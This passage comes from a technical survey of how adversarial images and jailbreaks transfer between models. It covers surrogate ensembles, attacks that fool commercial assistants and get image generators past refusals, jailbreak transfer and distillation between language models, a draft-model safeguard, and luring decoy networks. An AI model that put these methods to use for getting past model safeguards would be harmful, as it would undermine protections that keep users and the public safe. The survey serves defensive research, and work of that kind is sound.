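| DeCoWA | 98.7% | 20.7% | 59.8% | 7.2% |
| L2T | 95.1% | 80.5% | 63.2% | 41.5% |
| OPS | 98.8% | 19.7% | 90.6% | 13.0% |

*Success rates of attacks made on ResNet-50, from Wang and colleagues. VGG-16 is another convolutional network.*

The targeted attacks, which had to make the model give a chosen answer, did worse than the untargeted ones even though they ran for 300 steps instead of 10. OPS was the best untargeted method, but L2T was far ahead on targeted attacks. A defender who tested only OPS would badly underestimate the risk of targeted attacks.

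### Attacking several surrogates at once

An attacker who uses only one surrogate model may exploit a weakness that no other model has. A perturbation that fools several different models is less likely to depend on a weakness specific to one of them.

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, treat ensemble attacks as a sampling problem. The attacker wants to maximise the average loss over all the models they might face, but can compute it only for the N surrogates they hold. The resulting example falls short of the most transferable one by at most twice the largest gap between these two averages. More surrogates make the sample more representative. For simple fully connected networks, one term in their bound on the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so quadrupling the number of surrogates halves that term.

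Diversity helps as well. If the correct answer is y and the loss is the squared error, then for a given adversarial example

average loss = (average prediction − y)² + variance of the predictions

Yao and colleagues conclude that an attacker should choose surrogates that are both effective and different from one another, although the two aims conflict to some extent. But a higher average loss doesn't always mean more models fail. Suppose y = 1 and a model is right if its output is positive. Two models that both output −0.2 have an average squared loss of 1.44, and both are wrong. If they output 0.4 and −0.8 instead, the average rises to 1.80, but only one is wrong.

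Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, measured the effect with up to 64 surrogates. They made targeted attacks on 100 images with a budget of 8/255 and tested them on models whose designs were not among the surrogates. The success rate followed

ASR = α log T + C

where T is the number of surrogates and α and C depend on the test. Each doubling therefore added about the same number of percentage points. This can't continue indefinitely, since no rate exceeds 100%, and simply averaging the gradients of many models stopped working because they largely cancelled out. With methods that avoid the cancellation, the pattern also held for defended models. Adding surrogates raised the success rate by more than 20% against adversarially trained models and by more than 30% against DiffPure, a defence that uses an image generator to clean up its inputs.

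Using even a few surrogate models instead of one can make attacks transfer much more often. In tests by Wang and colleagues, untargeted attacks on Swin, a transformer, succeeded 28.1% of the time with ResNet-50 as the only surrogate and 65.3% of the time with four convolutional networks. However, a basic targeted ensemble attack succeeded less than 1% of the time against each of the four transformers tested.

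An attacker can therefore treat a decoy as one surrogate among many. A weakness found only on the decoy will then contribute little to the final attack.

### Hardened surrogates

*Defense That Attacks* reports that adversarially trained networks make better surrogates than ordinary ones. It tested 36 convolutional and transformer designs, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. For the transfer tests, the researchers used four small designs as surrogates and eight larger ones as targets, again in both versions. They attacked 2,000 ImageNet photographs with a perturbation budget of 16/255 and measured the targets' remaining accuracy, so a lower figure means stronger transfer.

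| Source of the attack | Ordinary targets | Hardened targets |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 78.3% | 64.3% |
| Ordinary surrogates | 32.88% | 48.09% |
| Hardened surrogates | 26.58% | 13.16% |

*Average accuracy of the eight targets, from *Defense That Attacks*. The first row averages its figures for the individual models.*

Attacks from hardened surrogates were stronger than attacks from ordinary ones, by 35 points against hardened targets but only about 6 points against ordinary targets. Closely related models were an exception. Attacks from an ordinary DenseNet121 cut the accuracy of the larger DenseNet201 from 74.80% to 8.45%, while attacks from a hardened DenseNet121 cut it to 11.95%.

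To find out why, the researchers used integrated gradients, which estimates how much each pixel contributed to a model's answer. For a photograph of an ostrich, the hardened DenseNet121 relied on the head, body and legs, while the ordinary version relied on feather texture and patches of background. Hardened models depend less on non-robust features, so an attack on one has to disrupt visible features such as the head and legs, which other models also use. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on a few example images rather than a measurement across all 36 designs.

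The hardening was also mild. Training covered changes of up to 2/255, while the attacks used changes eight times as large, so more strongly hardened targets might behave differently.

An ordinary decoy with a hardened real model would suit a defender best of the four combinations, because attacks made on ordinary surrogates cut the accuracy of hardened targets by only 16 points. However, the hardened targets were 14 points less accurate than the ordinary ones on unaltered photographs, and an attacker could use the difference in answers to tell the decoy from the real model.

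### Matched and mismatched pairs

Models that share a design often share training data too, which makes it hard to tell which similarity helps attacks transfer. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* separates these factors by testing 60 detectors, one for each combination of six backbones (the underlying network designs), two kinds of pretraining and five training sets, which gives 3,540 ordered pairs of different detectors. The attacker aimed to make a manipulated face pass as authentic, with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

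The researchers used AutoAttack, which combines several standard methods, and CW-EOT, which searches for perturbations that still work after small rotations, shifts and added noise. Both attacks succeeded more than 99% of the time on the detector used to create the perturbations. To measure the effect of sharing one property, the researchers compared pairs of detectors that shared it with pairs that did not, keeping the other properties fixed.

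| Property shared by source and target | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone | +22.34 | +13.48 |
| Pretraining | +9.39 | +21.25 |
| Training data | +3.19 | +19.03 |
| Broad family (convolutional or transformer) | +3.73 | +7.12 |

*Increase in attack success rate, in percentage points, from *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?**

The researchers suggest that a shared backbone may give two models similar gradients near each image, and that shared training data may lead different backbones to rely on the same fragile cues. They did not measure gradients or features to test this. They also trained each configuration only once, so they couldn't tell how much the results vary between training runs.

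Pretraining is the most practical concern for a decoy designer. Many companies fine-tune the same public models, and these results suggest that fine-tuning does not remove many of the inherited weaknesses. A decoy and a real model built from the same public model may therefore share weaknesses even if the defender fine-tunes them on different data.

Averaged over all sources, only 7.21% of AutoAttack's examples and 19.52% of CW-EOT's transferred. These averages understate how vulnerable the detectors were. The researchers also counted an image as vulnerable if any available adversarial version of it fooled the target. By that measure, an average of 96.37% of images were vulnerable when every other detector could be a source and both attacks were allowed. The figure was still 64.48% without sources that shared the target's backbone or were trained on all the manipulated images used to train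 the target.

This stricter test still left 30 or 40 sources for each target, so there were 60 or 80 altered versions of each image. An attacker would need feedback from the target to know which version worked, so 64.48% is an upper limit for this set of attacks, not the expected result of a single attempt. The result still shows that a low transfer rate from one, possibly mismatched, surrogate is poor evidence that the target is robust.

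### Commercial systems

Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, tested whether attacks transfer to commercial assistants that answer questions about images. They prepared the adversarial images on public CLIP models, which represent pictures and text in a shared form so that a photograph is close to its description. They did not know the commercial systems' design or parameters, and they chose to use only long-established methods.

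In one test, researchers altered photographs of eight well-documented historical events and asked six systems whether the events were real. Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview called the events fake in 100% of attempts, Grok 4.2 in 97.5%, GPT 5.4 and Llama 4 Maverick in 67.5%, Qwen 3.6 Plus in 47.5% and Claude Opus 4.6 in 37.5%. Eight photographs are too few for a precise ranking, but every system called at least some of the events fake.

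A second test used 90 portraits of ten public figures, each altered to make an AI system mistake the person for one of the other nine. GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 refuse to identify people, so Zhang and colleagues tested four other systems.

| System | Failed to name the real person | Named the attacker's chosen person |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.2 | 95.6% | 54.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95.6% | 35.6% |
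| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 87.8% | 48.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.4% | 22.2% |

*Results with a budget of 8/255, from Zhang and colleagues.*

The targeted rates fell almost to zero with a budget of 4/255 and rose substantially at 16/255. In another test, three image generators refused to redraw a set of explicit pictures but accepted between 70% and 100% of the requests after small changes to the pictures.

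Visible text was a major obstacle to these attacks. When Zhang and colleagues altered only the photograph in a screenshot of a news article, the attack failed on every system, apparently because the systems could read the unaltered text. Attacks on photographs of medicine boxes needed a perturbation budget of 32/255, and the systems' answers still often mentioned the name printed on the box. Long answers could also expose an attack by describing something that was not in the picture.

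The perturbations were sometimes visible, especially at high resolution. Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all said that an original portrait and its altered version, shown side by side, were of different people. When asked which picture someone had manipulated, they chose correctly because of the visible noise. A system that can notice an alteration can therefore still give the wrong answer to an ordinary question about the image.

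Zhang and colleagues suggest that these attacks transfer because they change the image at the level of concepts. When they optimised random noise to match a phrase about a person smoking, a recognisable figure with a cigarette appeared, along with fragments of the phrase itself. Such a perturbation should affect any system that represents images much as CLIP does. The explanation for hardened surrogates is similar, since in both cases the attack changes features that many models use.

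### Choosing surrogates for a test

Cox and Bunzel propose testing a model against both similar and dissimilar surrogates, with similarity measured by centred kernel alignment (CKA). The dissimilar surrogates may reveal weaknesses that the similar ones miss. Cox and Bunzel recommend using at least three surrogates, preferably five or more, and estimating risk from the results by regression.

They did not test the proposal, and their suggested thresholds come from convolutional networks, so other kinds of model may need different ones. The detector results also suggest that a single similarity score is not enough, because the kind of similarity that mattered changed with the attack. A more careful test would vary the surrogates' backbone, pretraining and training data, and use several attack methods on single surrogates and on groups of them. It would also report the number of images on which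 at least one attack succeeded, since an average over surrogates can hide the most dangerous surrogates.

### Keeping an attack on the decoy

A defender can find two models between which a particular attack rarely transfers, but other attacks may still transfer often. The plain gradient attack on ResNet-50 fooled the vision transformer only 7.5% of the time, but a decoy built on that pair would offer little protection against OPS, whose untargeted attacks transferred 90.6% of the time.

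The easiest way to make a decoy convincing is to reuse the real model's backbone, pretraining and data, which should help it give similar answers. But each of these made attacks transfer more often between the deepfake detectors. Using different ones reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, as the 64.48% result shows. An attacker can also ignore the decoy and prepare the attack on public models, as Zhang and colleagues did with CLIP.

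Repeated attempts weaken the protection further. Zhang and colleagues point out that even if a defence stopped 95% of attempts, an attacker could prepare several versions of an attack and test them through the system's public interface or a private account. A decoy can help only if it prevents the attacker from learning which versions work on the real model.

Targeted attacks and attacks that use very small perturbations still transfer much less often, so a decoy with a different design and training history might give useful protection against them. If the attacker needs only to cause any wrong answer, a decoy that merely differs from the real model is not enough, and the defender would have to train the two models specifically not to share weaknesses.

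## Transfer of jailbreaks between language models

Jailbreaks get around a language model's safety training, whereas adversarial photographs make a model misidentify what they show. Jailbreakers have an added reason to practise on a surrogate, because nobody can ban them for attacking their own model. In a talk on jailbreak transfer, Angell (2026) mentioned that leading AI companies had emailed some researchers to ask what they were trying to do.

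### What changes when the attack is a prompt

An attacker can change a prompt only in whole tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The best-known automated attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses the gradient to choose which tokens to swap, producing a string of near-nonsense that the attacker adds to the request. Other attacks rewrite the request in ordinary language, such as an appeal to authority, or disguise it with a cipher. According to Angell, GCG no longer works well on most current models, and rewritten requests succeed most often.

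Success is also harder to measure. A classifier is either right or wrong, while a chatbot may refuse, comply or give a useless answer, and its response may change when the prompt is repeated. Researchers usually have a second language model, the judge, score the answers. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, sampled ten answers to every prompt and had a judge score each from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully helpful with the harmful request). For nearly a fifth of the prompts, the ten scores ranged from 0 to 1. Judges also make mistakes. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) lowered their average non-refusal rate on jailbreak prompts from 52.8% to 27.8% after auditing the judge's labels. Transfer rates from studies with different judges are therefore hard to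 compare.

Jailbreaks that look nothing alike may still exploit the same weakness. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery extracted a direction in a model's internal activations from one type of jailbreak and used it to make quite different types less effective. Such a weakness could come from safety training, which happens late, or from the much longer pretraining on general text. If it comes from pretraining, giving a decoy different safety training would do little to make its weaknesses differ from the real model's.

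### Similar models share jailbreaks

Angell and colleagues looked for a way to predict transfer. They took 20 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with between 500 million and 70 billion parameters. Applying 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests gave them 10,329 prompts, and sampling ten answers per prompt from every model gave about two million answers. They summarised each set of ten scores in two ways:

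- **Jailbreak strength** is the average of the ten scores.
- **Jailbreak success** is the highest of the ten.

If a prompt draws nine refusals and one answer that scores 0.8, its strength is 0.08 and its success is 0.8. Success matters most to an attacker who can keep trying, while strength measures how thoroughly the prompt disables the safeguards.

The researchers measured the similarity of two models without using any harmful text:

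1. Give both models the same 10,000 harmless instructions.
2. Record each model's activations at the last token of each prompt, four-fifths of the way through its layers.
3. For each instruction, list the 100 other instructions whose activations lie closest to it in that model.
4. Compare the two models' lists.

If G and G′ are the sets of all instruction–neighbour pairs in the two models, their mutual nearest-neighbour similarity is

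|G ∩ G′| / |G ∪ G′|

The similarity score is 1 if the two models' neighbour lists are identical, 0.33 if the models share half of their neighbours, and about 0.005 if the lists match only by chance. The score depends only on which instructions lie close together, so rotating or rescaling a model's activations doesn't change it. It also works for models with different numbers of layers and dimensions.

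Angell and colleagues tested all 380 ordered pairs of source and target among twenty models. For each pair, they measured how well a prompt's strength on the source predicted its success on the target, counting any score of at least 0.5 as a success. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a prompt that worked on the target was stronger on the source than one that failed on the target. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect prediction gives 1. They then averaged the two directions for each pair of models.

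No pair of very similar models showed weak transfer, but some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer, so a defender can't rely on low similarity to keep attacks from spreading. In his talk, Angell called the overall correlation between similarity and transfer loose. It was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, although only six of the 20 models were that large and three of those were versions of Llama 3. The AUROC measures ranking, not the number of attacks that get through, so a target that only a few prompts could break would still have a high AUROC if those few were the strongest on the source model.

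A listener at the talk objected that a model would represent harmless prompts almost identically before and after refusal training, yet would refuse harmful requests only afterwards. Angell replied that using harmless prompts makes the test harder to pass, so a correlation found that way is stronger evidence. That is reasonable, but all 20 models had already been trained as chat assistants, so the experiment didn't include such a before-and-after pair.

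### Copying a model's harmless answers

The correlation might have another cause, such as training data that models in one family share. Angell and colleagues therefore changed the similarity through distillation, training one model (the student) to imitate the answers of another (the teacher). They trained the student on the teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions and added 5,120 of the student's own refusals so that it would keep its safeguards. The teacher received no harmful requests during data collection, so the student had no examples of what the teacher would refuse.

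The experiment used three pairs of models from different families. After one pass through the data, the similarity between Gemma-2 27B (the teacher) and Qwen-2.5 14B (the student) had risen from 0.28 to 0.42, which means they shared about 59 out of 100 neighbours, up from about 44. The other two pairs gained 0.10 to 0.12. Most of the change came early in training.

Jailbreaks that were strong on the student then worked better on the teacher. This happened in all three pairs and at every strength threshold tested, from 0.5 to 0.9, for both the original prompts and new GCG attacks optimised on the student.

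The experiment makes a causal link between similarity and transfer more plausible but doesn't isolate it. Transfer didn't rise in step with similarity during training, and distillation also changes other things, such as the style of the student's answers. Three pairs, each trained once with the same settings, can't separate these effects. The later version of the paper, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, nevertheless attributes transfer to shared representations rather than incidental flaws.

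The practical risk is the same whatever explains the transfer. In the surrogate attack by Papernot and colleagues, the attacker had to send altered images to the real model. An attacker can copy a chatbot by distillation using only ordinary questions, which a filter for harmful requests would let through. A decoy trained to imitate the real model's ordinary answers might pick up the real model's weaknesses in the same way.

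An attacker may not need those questions if the real model is a fine-tuned version of a public one. *One Leak Away* (2025) trained simple classifiers on a pretrained model's activations to predict which jailbreaks would work on models fine-tuned from it. The predictions were right about 75% of the time for a fine-tuned model left out of the training.

### Same training data, different jailbreaks

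Fine-tuned versions of one model inherit the same pretrained parameters, so Chang and colleagues tested how much two models have in common if they share only the training data. They started with 75 base models, three for each of 25 sets of pretraining data. They then made two safety-trained versions of each, using the same examples in a different order. Each of these 150 models had a billion parameters and answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. For every pair of models, they correlated how often each prompt avoided a refusal, after correcting for the noise in such a small sample.

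| What the two models share | Correlation across prompts | Reliable jailbreaks that are also reliable on the other model | Pairs with the same best attack template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% | 67% |
| Pretraining data only | 0.811 | 60.9% | 27% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% | – |

*Results from Chang and colleagues. A reliable jailbreak avoids a refusal at least nine times in ten. All the models had the same safety training.*

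Most of the loss came from changing the pretraining run, and changing the data as well made little further difference. The random seed wasn't the main cause. When the researchers repeated a run with the same seed, tiny differences in the GPU calculations still produced models that correlated at only about 0.84 with the first ones.

Part of the remaining agreement has little to do with how the models are related, since some attack templates are strong against any model and some requests are easy to jailbreak on any model. When Chang and colleagues subtracted both effects, on the prompts where they could estimate them, the advantage of sharing a pretraining run over sharing only the data grew from 0.210 to 0.525. Transfer also depends on how the attacker finds the jailbreak. Lin and colleagues, in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks*, found that optimised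 token sequences overfit the source model's parameters, which limits their effect on other models.

These results show that transfer is unreliable for an attacker who needs one particular prompt to work, but more reliable for an attacker with a collection of strong prompts. The 10% of prompts that worked best on one model worked 93% as often on a model from a separate training run on the same data, and 92% as often on a model trained on different data.

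Chang and colleagues could also identify a model's pretraining run from which prompts succeeded against it. With 50 random prompts, answered 20 times each, they could pick out the other model from the same run among 75 candidates 98% of the time. A defender might build a decoy on a separate pretraining run to give it different weaknesses, but an attacker who had tested both models could then use those differences to tell them apart. The gap between sharing a run and sharing only the data was similar at 150 million, 300 million and one billion parameters, but the researchers tested nothing larger, so it is uncertain how far these findings apply to large commercial models.

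### Image jailbreaks

Many language models also accept pictures, and an attacker can optimise a picture to jailbreak them. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) tested these attacks on more than 40 open vision-language models. An image optimised on one model always jailbroke that model, usually within 500 steps, but had little or no effect on any other, even one with the same language model or vision network. An image optimised on eight models at once jailbroke all eight but none outside the group. There had been reason to expect transfer, because text jailbreaks and adversarial images both transferred between models, and using several surrogates had greatly improved transfer between image classifiers.

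Schaeffer and colleagues found some transfer of image jailbreaks between near-copies of a model. When models started from identical parameters and differed only in some extra training data, an image optimised against one raised the harmfulness score of another's answers from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the attacked model. Further training of the same model gradually weakened the effect. An image made after one pass through the training data scored about 40% after three passes, compared with about 30% for no attack. Optimising an image on eight near-copies gave strong transfer to another, except when the target had gone through a different sequence of training stages.

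*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* explains the difference by where the attack enters the model. Suppose a network turns its input x into an internal representation φ(x) and then computes the output w · φ(x). A second network always gives the same outputs, but its internal representation is rotated. Any change to the input affects both networks equally. A change δ made directly to the representation alters the first network's output by w · δ and the second's by w · (Qδ), where Q describes the rotation. If the rotation is random and the representation has H dimensions, the attacker's best δ has an average effect on the second network of about

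√(2 / (πH))

times its effect on the first, and it is as likely to push the output the wrong way as the right way. For H = 4,096, the width of some of the Llama models, the fraction is about 1.2%. Real networks differ by more than a rotation, so this is only an illustration.

In many vision-language models, a small network called a projector converts the image into vectors for the language model. Models trained separately have different projectors. According to the later version of the paper, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, an image therefore acts like a change to the model's internal representation, while text enters through a shared set of tokens.

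The researchers tested this on 16 vision-language models from the collection Schaeffer and colleagues had mainly used. Text jailbreaks optimised on two of the models succeeded on the other 14 at rates from 0 to 100%. Image attacks also transferred when the researchers bypassed the projector and optimised the vectors it normally passes to the language model.

They also attacked text-only models with soft prompts, which are learned vectors placed before the user's words. These mostly failed on independently developed models but worked well across 13 versions of one Llama model, saved at different points of fine-tuning. The average cosine similarity between the activations of any two versions was above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independent models. Rotating a model's activations doesn't change its score on the nearest-neighbour measure that Angell and colleagues used, so two models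 could score highly and share text jailbreaks even if a soft prompt made for one had no effect on the other.

The negative result from 2024 no longer holds for every attack. *Jailbreak Connectivity* (2026) reports jailbreaks that transfer from one current open vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, to two others, InternVL3.5-8B and Gemma-3-12B. The method uses two classifiers to steer the attack towards transfer. Removing either classifier lowered the success rate on the other two models by 15 to 31 percentage points, but slightly raised it on Qwen.

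### Testing a prompt on a small model first

Defenders can use transfer too. In *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026) have a small draft model answer each prompt first, and then they check its answer. Unlike the designer of a separate decoy, a defender using this method wants attacks to transfer. The draft model doesn't have to pass for the real one, because attackers never see its answers.

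A filter that reads only the prompt can miss a jailbreak that looks harmless or confusing by itself. Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier, caught only 71.6% of the prompts that AutoDAN, an automated attack, had produced against Llama-3-70B. The classifier can read the real model's answer as well, but then it has to wait for that answer. The draft-model system works as follows:

1. A draft model with 125 or 135 million parameters writes 20 answers to the prompt.
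2. Llama Guard 2 reads each answer together with the prompt and labels it safe or unsafe.
3. If more than 15% of the answers are unsafe (at least four out of 20), the system refuses the request. Otherwise it sends the prompt to the real model.

Cai and colleagues first tested whether jailbreaks made for three large models worked on six small ones. GCG prompts transferred up to 88% of the time, while AutoDAN's rates peaked at 53% and were mostly below 20%. Requests about hacking and violence transferred more often than requests about fraud or drugs. Harmless prompts almost never produced an unsafe answer, so even a few unsafe answers out of 20 are suspicious.

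The threshold still matters for attacks that transfer weakly. If each answer had an independent 10% chance of being unsafe, the system would block the prompt only 13% of the time. Blocking after a single unsafe answer would raise that to 88%, but in the researchers' tests this rule rejected more harmless prompts as the number of answers grew.

| Safeguard | Time to block an attack | Harmless prompts accepted |
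|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2, prompt only | 0.3–0.4 seconds | 98% |
| Llama Guard 2, prompt and real model's answer | Up to 8.8 seconds with Phi-3, over 334 with Qwen-1.5 | 98–99% |
| Draft model and Llama Guard 2 | 0.4–1.4 seconds | 98% |

*Results from Cai and colleagues.*

With the 125-million-parameter draft model, the system reduced the share of attacks that got through by an average of 32.4% compared with the prompt-only filter. The reduction was 57% on GCG and 7.74% on AutoDAN. The average reduction was 17.38% compared with the filter that reads the real model's answers, but the standard deviation was 44.65%, so the draft model probably did worse in some tests. It did consistently better with Llama-3 as the real model.

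The extra step added only 0.59% to the response time for harmless prompts. The false positive rate of 2% comes from general writing, reasoning and knowledge tasks, and could be higher for harmless questions on sensitive subjects. In the researchers' separate analysis of the threshold, accuracy on harmless prompts reached 95% at a threshold of 20%, which is hard to reconcile with 98% at the stricter threshold of 15%.

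Cai and colleagues did not test an adaptive attacker, who would look for a prompt that works on the real model but not on the draft model. They argue that optimising such a prompt would be difficult because the two models divide text into different tokens. This argument applies mainly to attacks that search token by token, since an attacker who rewrites requests in ordinary language doesn't need a shared vocabulary. The difference in ability between the models may be a larger problem, because a 125-million-parameter model could fail to follow a complicated request that the real model would answer.

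## Decoy networks whose weaknesses the real model does not share

Two models trained in the ordinary way share many weaknesses, so a defender who wants their weaknesses to differ has to train for that. Bernhard, Moëllic and Dutertre (2020) did this with a decoy network placed in front of the real model in *Luring of transferable adversarial perturbations in the black-box paradigm*.

The real model, M, is a trained image classifier with fixed parameters. The added network, P, alters an image without changing its size and passes the result to M. The attacker can query only the combination, M∘P, and not M alone. On ordinary images, M∘P should give the same answer as M. On an adversarial example made against M∘P, M alone should give a different answer from M∘P, ideally the correct one.

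### The luring loss

For an image x, M gives every class a score and answers with the highest-scoring class, M(x). Let a be M's second choice, and let h(c) be the score that M∘P gives to class c. P learns by minimising

L = −λ · (h(M(x)) − h(a)) + max(0, h(b) − h(M(x)))

where b is the strongest rival to M(x) in the scores from M∘P.

The first term rewards M∘P for widening the gap between its scores for M's first and second choices. If M ranks "cat" first and "dog" second for an image, training pushes M∘P to score "cat" far above "dog". The second term is zero as long as M∘P also ranks "cat" first. It is needed because the first term compares only two classes, and a third could overtake both. Bernhard and colleagues define b as the second-highest class in M∘P, but the penalty would then disappear whenever M(x) came second, so b has to mean the highest class other than M(x).

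The luring coefficient λ sets the balance between the two terms. In this example with invented scores, M's first choice is "cat" and its second is "dog":

| Scores from M∘P | Answer | Loss with λ = 1 | Loss with λ = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat 6, dog 2, ship 3 | cat | −4 | −0.6 |
| cat 6, dog −2, ship 7 | ship | −7 | −0.2 |

Training would favour the second set of scores with λ = 1, even though the answer is wrong, and the first set with λ = 0.15. Bernhard and colleagues used 0.15 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for MNIST, ImageNet and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers.

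The training loop is short:

1. Freeze M and give P random starting parameters.
2. Take a batch of training images. They need no labels, because M supplies the answers.
3. Run each image through M to find M(x) and a, and through M∘P to find the scores and b.
4. Average the loss over the batch and adjust P's parameters to reduce it.
5. Repeat from step 2. On CIFAR-10, this took 216 passes through the data.

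The method builds on the theory of Ilyas and colleagues that attacks transfer because models rely on the same non-robust features. Where M uses a feature f(x), M∘P uses f(P(x)). A perturbation may change f(P(x)) but hardly affect f(x), so M still classifies the input correctly. Or it may change both differently, so M and M∘P make different mistakes. Bernhard and colleagues expect these cases to be common because the loss forces M∘P to relate M's two highest-scoring classes in a new way, which should require different features.

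This hypothesis is plausible, but the loss doesn't enforce it, because training uses only unaltered images and never measures a gradient or an attack. To check for the effect, the researchers counted the pixels for which a small change raises a class's score in one network and lowers it in the other. In 81% to 89% of the SVHN and CIFAR-10 images, depending on the class, luring produced more of these pixels than the other ways of training P that they tried.

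### Detecting an attack or hiding the real model

A defender can use the luring network in two ways. The first is to run both M and M∘P on every input within a single system and treat disagreement as a sign of attack. An adversarial example then gets through only if both networks give the same wrong answer.

In the second, the two networks are deployed in different systems. A manufacturer might put M∘P in cheap consumer devices and keep M for a critical system with strict access control. Attackers can practise on a device they have bought, but the attack has to work on M. The critical system doesn't compare the two networks' answers, so the defence helps only if M answers correctly.

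A detector that compares the answers of M and M∘P also flags some harmless inputs, and the headline results omit these false positives. On CIFAR-10, M classifies 89.3% of ordinary test images correctly and M∘P 85.3%, while both models are correct on 82.2%. Only M is therefore right on 7.1% of the images and only M∘P on 3.1%, so the detector would flag at least 10.2% of harmless inputs. The same calculation gives a false positive rate of at least 2.7% on MNIST, 4.7% on SVHN and 13.8% on ImageNet. These disagreements also limit the decoy's fidelity, since M∘P can match M on at most 89.8% of the CIFAR-10 images.

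The loss of accuracy is smaller. In relative terms, M∘P was less accurate than M on ordinary images by 1.7% on MNIST, 4.3% on SVHN and 4.5% on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 71.3% to 65.3%, a relative loss of 8.4%.

### Results against transfer attacks

Bernhard and colleagues attacked M∘P using 1,000 images from each dataset that the models had classified correctly. In their strongest test, they used four gradient-based methods designed for transfer and kept the most damaging result. This gave the attacker more access than the defence is meant to allow, because computing those gradients requires the parameters of M∘P. They also chose the attack settings that worked best against M, which a real attacker could not do without access to M.

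The experiments compared luring with three other ways of training the same arrangement of networks. The first retrained P and M together as an ordinary classifier. The second trained P as an autoencoder to reproduce its input. The third trained P to make M∘P copy M's confidence scores.

| Dataset and budget | M's accuracy with the best comparison design | M's accuracy with luring | Attacks detected or harmless with luring |
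|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 0.03 | 41% | 81% | 87% |
| SVHN, 0.08 | 6% | 48% | 67% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.02 | 49% | 58% | 64% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.03 | 24% | 30% | 39% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 23% | 40% | 55% |
| ImageNet, 6/255 | 8% | 18% | 33% |

*Results under the strongest transfer attack, from Bernhard and colleagues. ImageNet had only one comparison design, the one that copies M's scores.*

The effect is large on house numbers and small on CIFAR-10. At a perturbation size of 0.03 (about 8/255), luring left M only 6 percentage points more accurate than retraining the two networks together. Seven in ten attacks still fooled M, and 61% produced the same wrong answer from both networks, so comparing the answers would not have detected them.

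Attackers who could only query M∘P did worse. Under two query-only attacks, M kept 59% and 65% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 0.03, and 94% and 84% on SVHN at 0.08. These tests are closer to the situation the defence was designed for, but their results also depend on how good query-based attacks were in 2020.

Combining luring with adversarial training gave much better results. When M was a hardened network, it kept 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 0.03, although its accuracy on ordinary images was only 79%. It is hard to tell how much luring contributed, because the experiment didn't include a hardened M behind an ordinary P. Mądry and colleagues' hardened network resisted most attacks transferred from an ordinary one without any decoy.

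### An attacker who knows about the luring network

According to Bernhard and colleagues, the defence fails if attackers obtain the parameters of M∘P, because they can then remove P and attack M directly. It also fails if attackers can query M, because they can use M's outputs to search for an adversarial example and ignore the decoy.

The detection system comes close to breaking the second condition. If it visibly rejects inputs on which the networks disagree, the attacker learns something about M from every rejection. When the system accepts an input and returns a wrong answer, the attacker learns that M gave the same wrong answer. They can search for such an input by trial and error, as they would against any other black box. The defender could log disagreements silently instead, but the system would then have to return a suspect answer.

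Bernhard and colleagues also considered an adaptive attacker who knows that the defender used the luring loss. They argue that this knowledge does not help because the attacker would have to reverse the loss's effect on the outputs of M∘P, which they consider prohibitively difficult. They did not test this, and the argument covers only an attacker who keeps working on M∘P. An attacker who knows that M∘P's gradients are misleading has good reason to use another model's gradients.

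An attacker's simplest alternative is to prepare the attack on a public model trained for the same task. In *PubDef*, Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) tested undefended classifiers against attacks prepared on 24 public models. The most damaging attack reduced accuracy from 96.3% to zero on CIFAR-10 and from 80.4% to zero on ImageNet. M is usually an undefended classifier too. Preparing an attack on a public model doesn't involve P, so P can't misdirect it.

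If no suitable public model exists, the attacker can train a surrogate on the decoy's answers, using the method of Papernot and colleagues. The closer M∘P comes to M on ordinary images, the better those answers serve as labels for copying M. It is uncertain whether the surrogate would also learn the misleading weaknesses that P adds. Altered images would probably reveal more of these weaknesses than ordinary ones, so an attacker who knows about the decoy might query it only with ordinary images.

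An attacker who knows the loss could also train their own M and P, find which perturbations transfer from the combination to M alone, and try similar ones on the real system. This would take more work than downloading a public model, but it doesn't require reversing anything.

Bernhard and colleagues suggest a future version in which the defender publishes a separate model with a different architecture, trained with the luring loss. Attackers could then inspect every parameter of the decoy without finding the real model, M, inside it.

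### Giving each copy different weaknesses

Other defenders have tried to reduce transfer without deceiving the attacker. If a company sells the same security camera to households and banks, an attacker can buy the household camera and use it to prepare an attack on the bank's. This problem is much like the one luring addresses. The company could give its customers cameras that run different machine-learning models, so that each model is a poor surrogate for the others.

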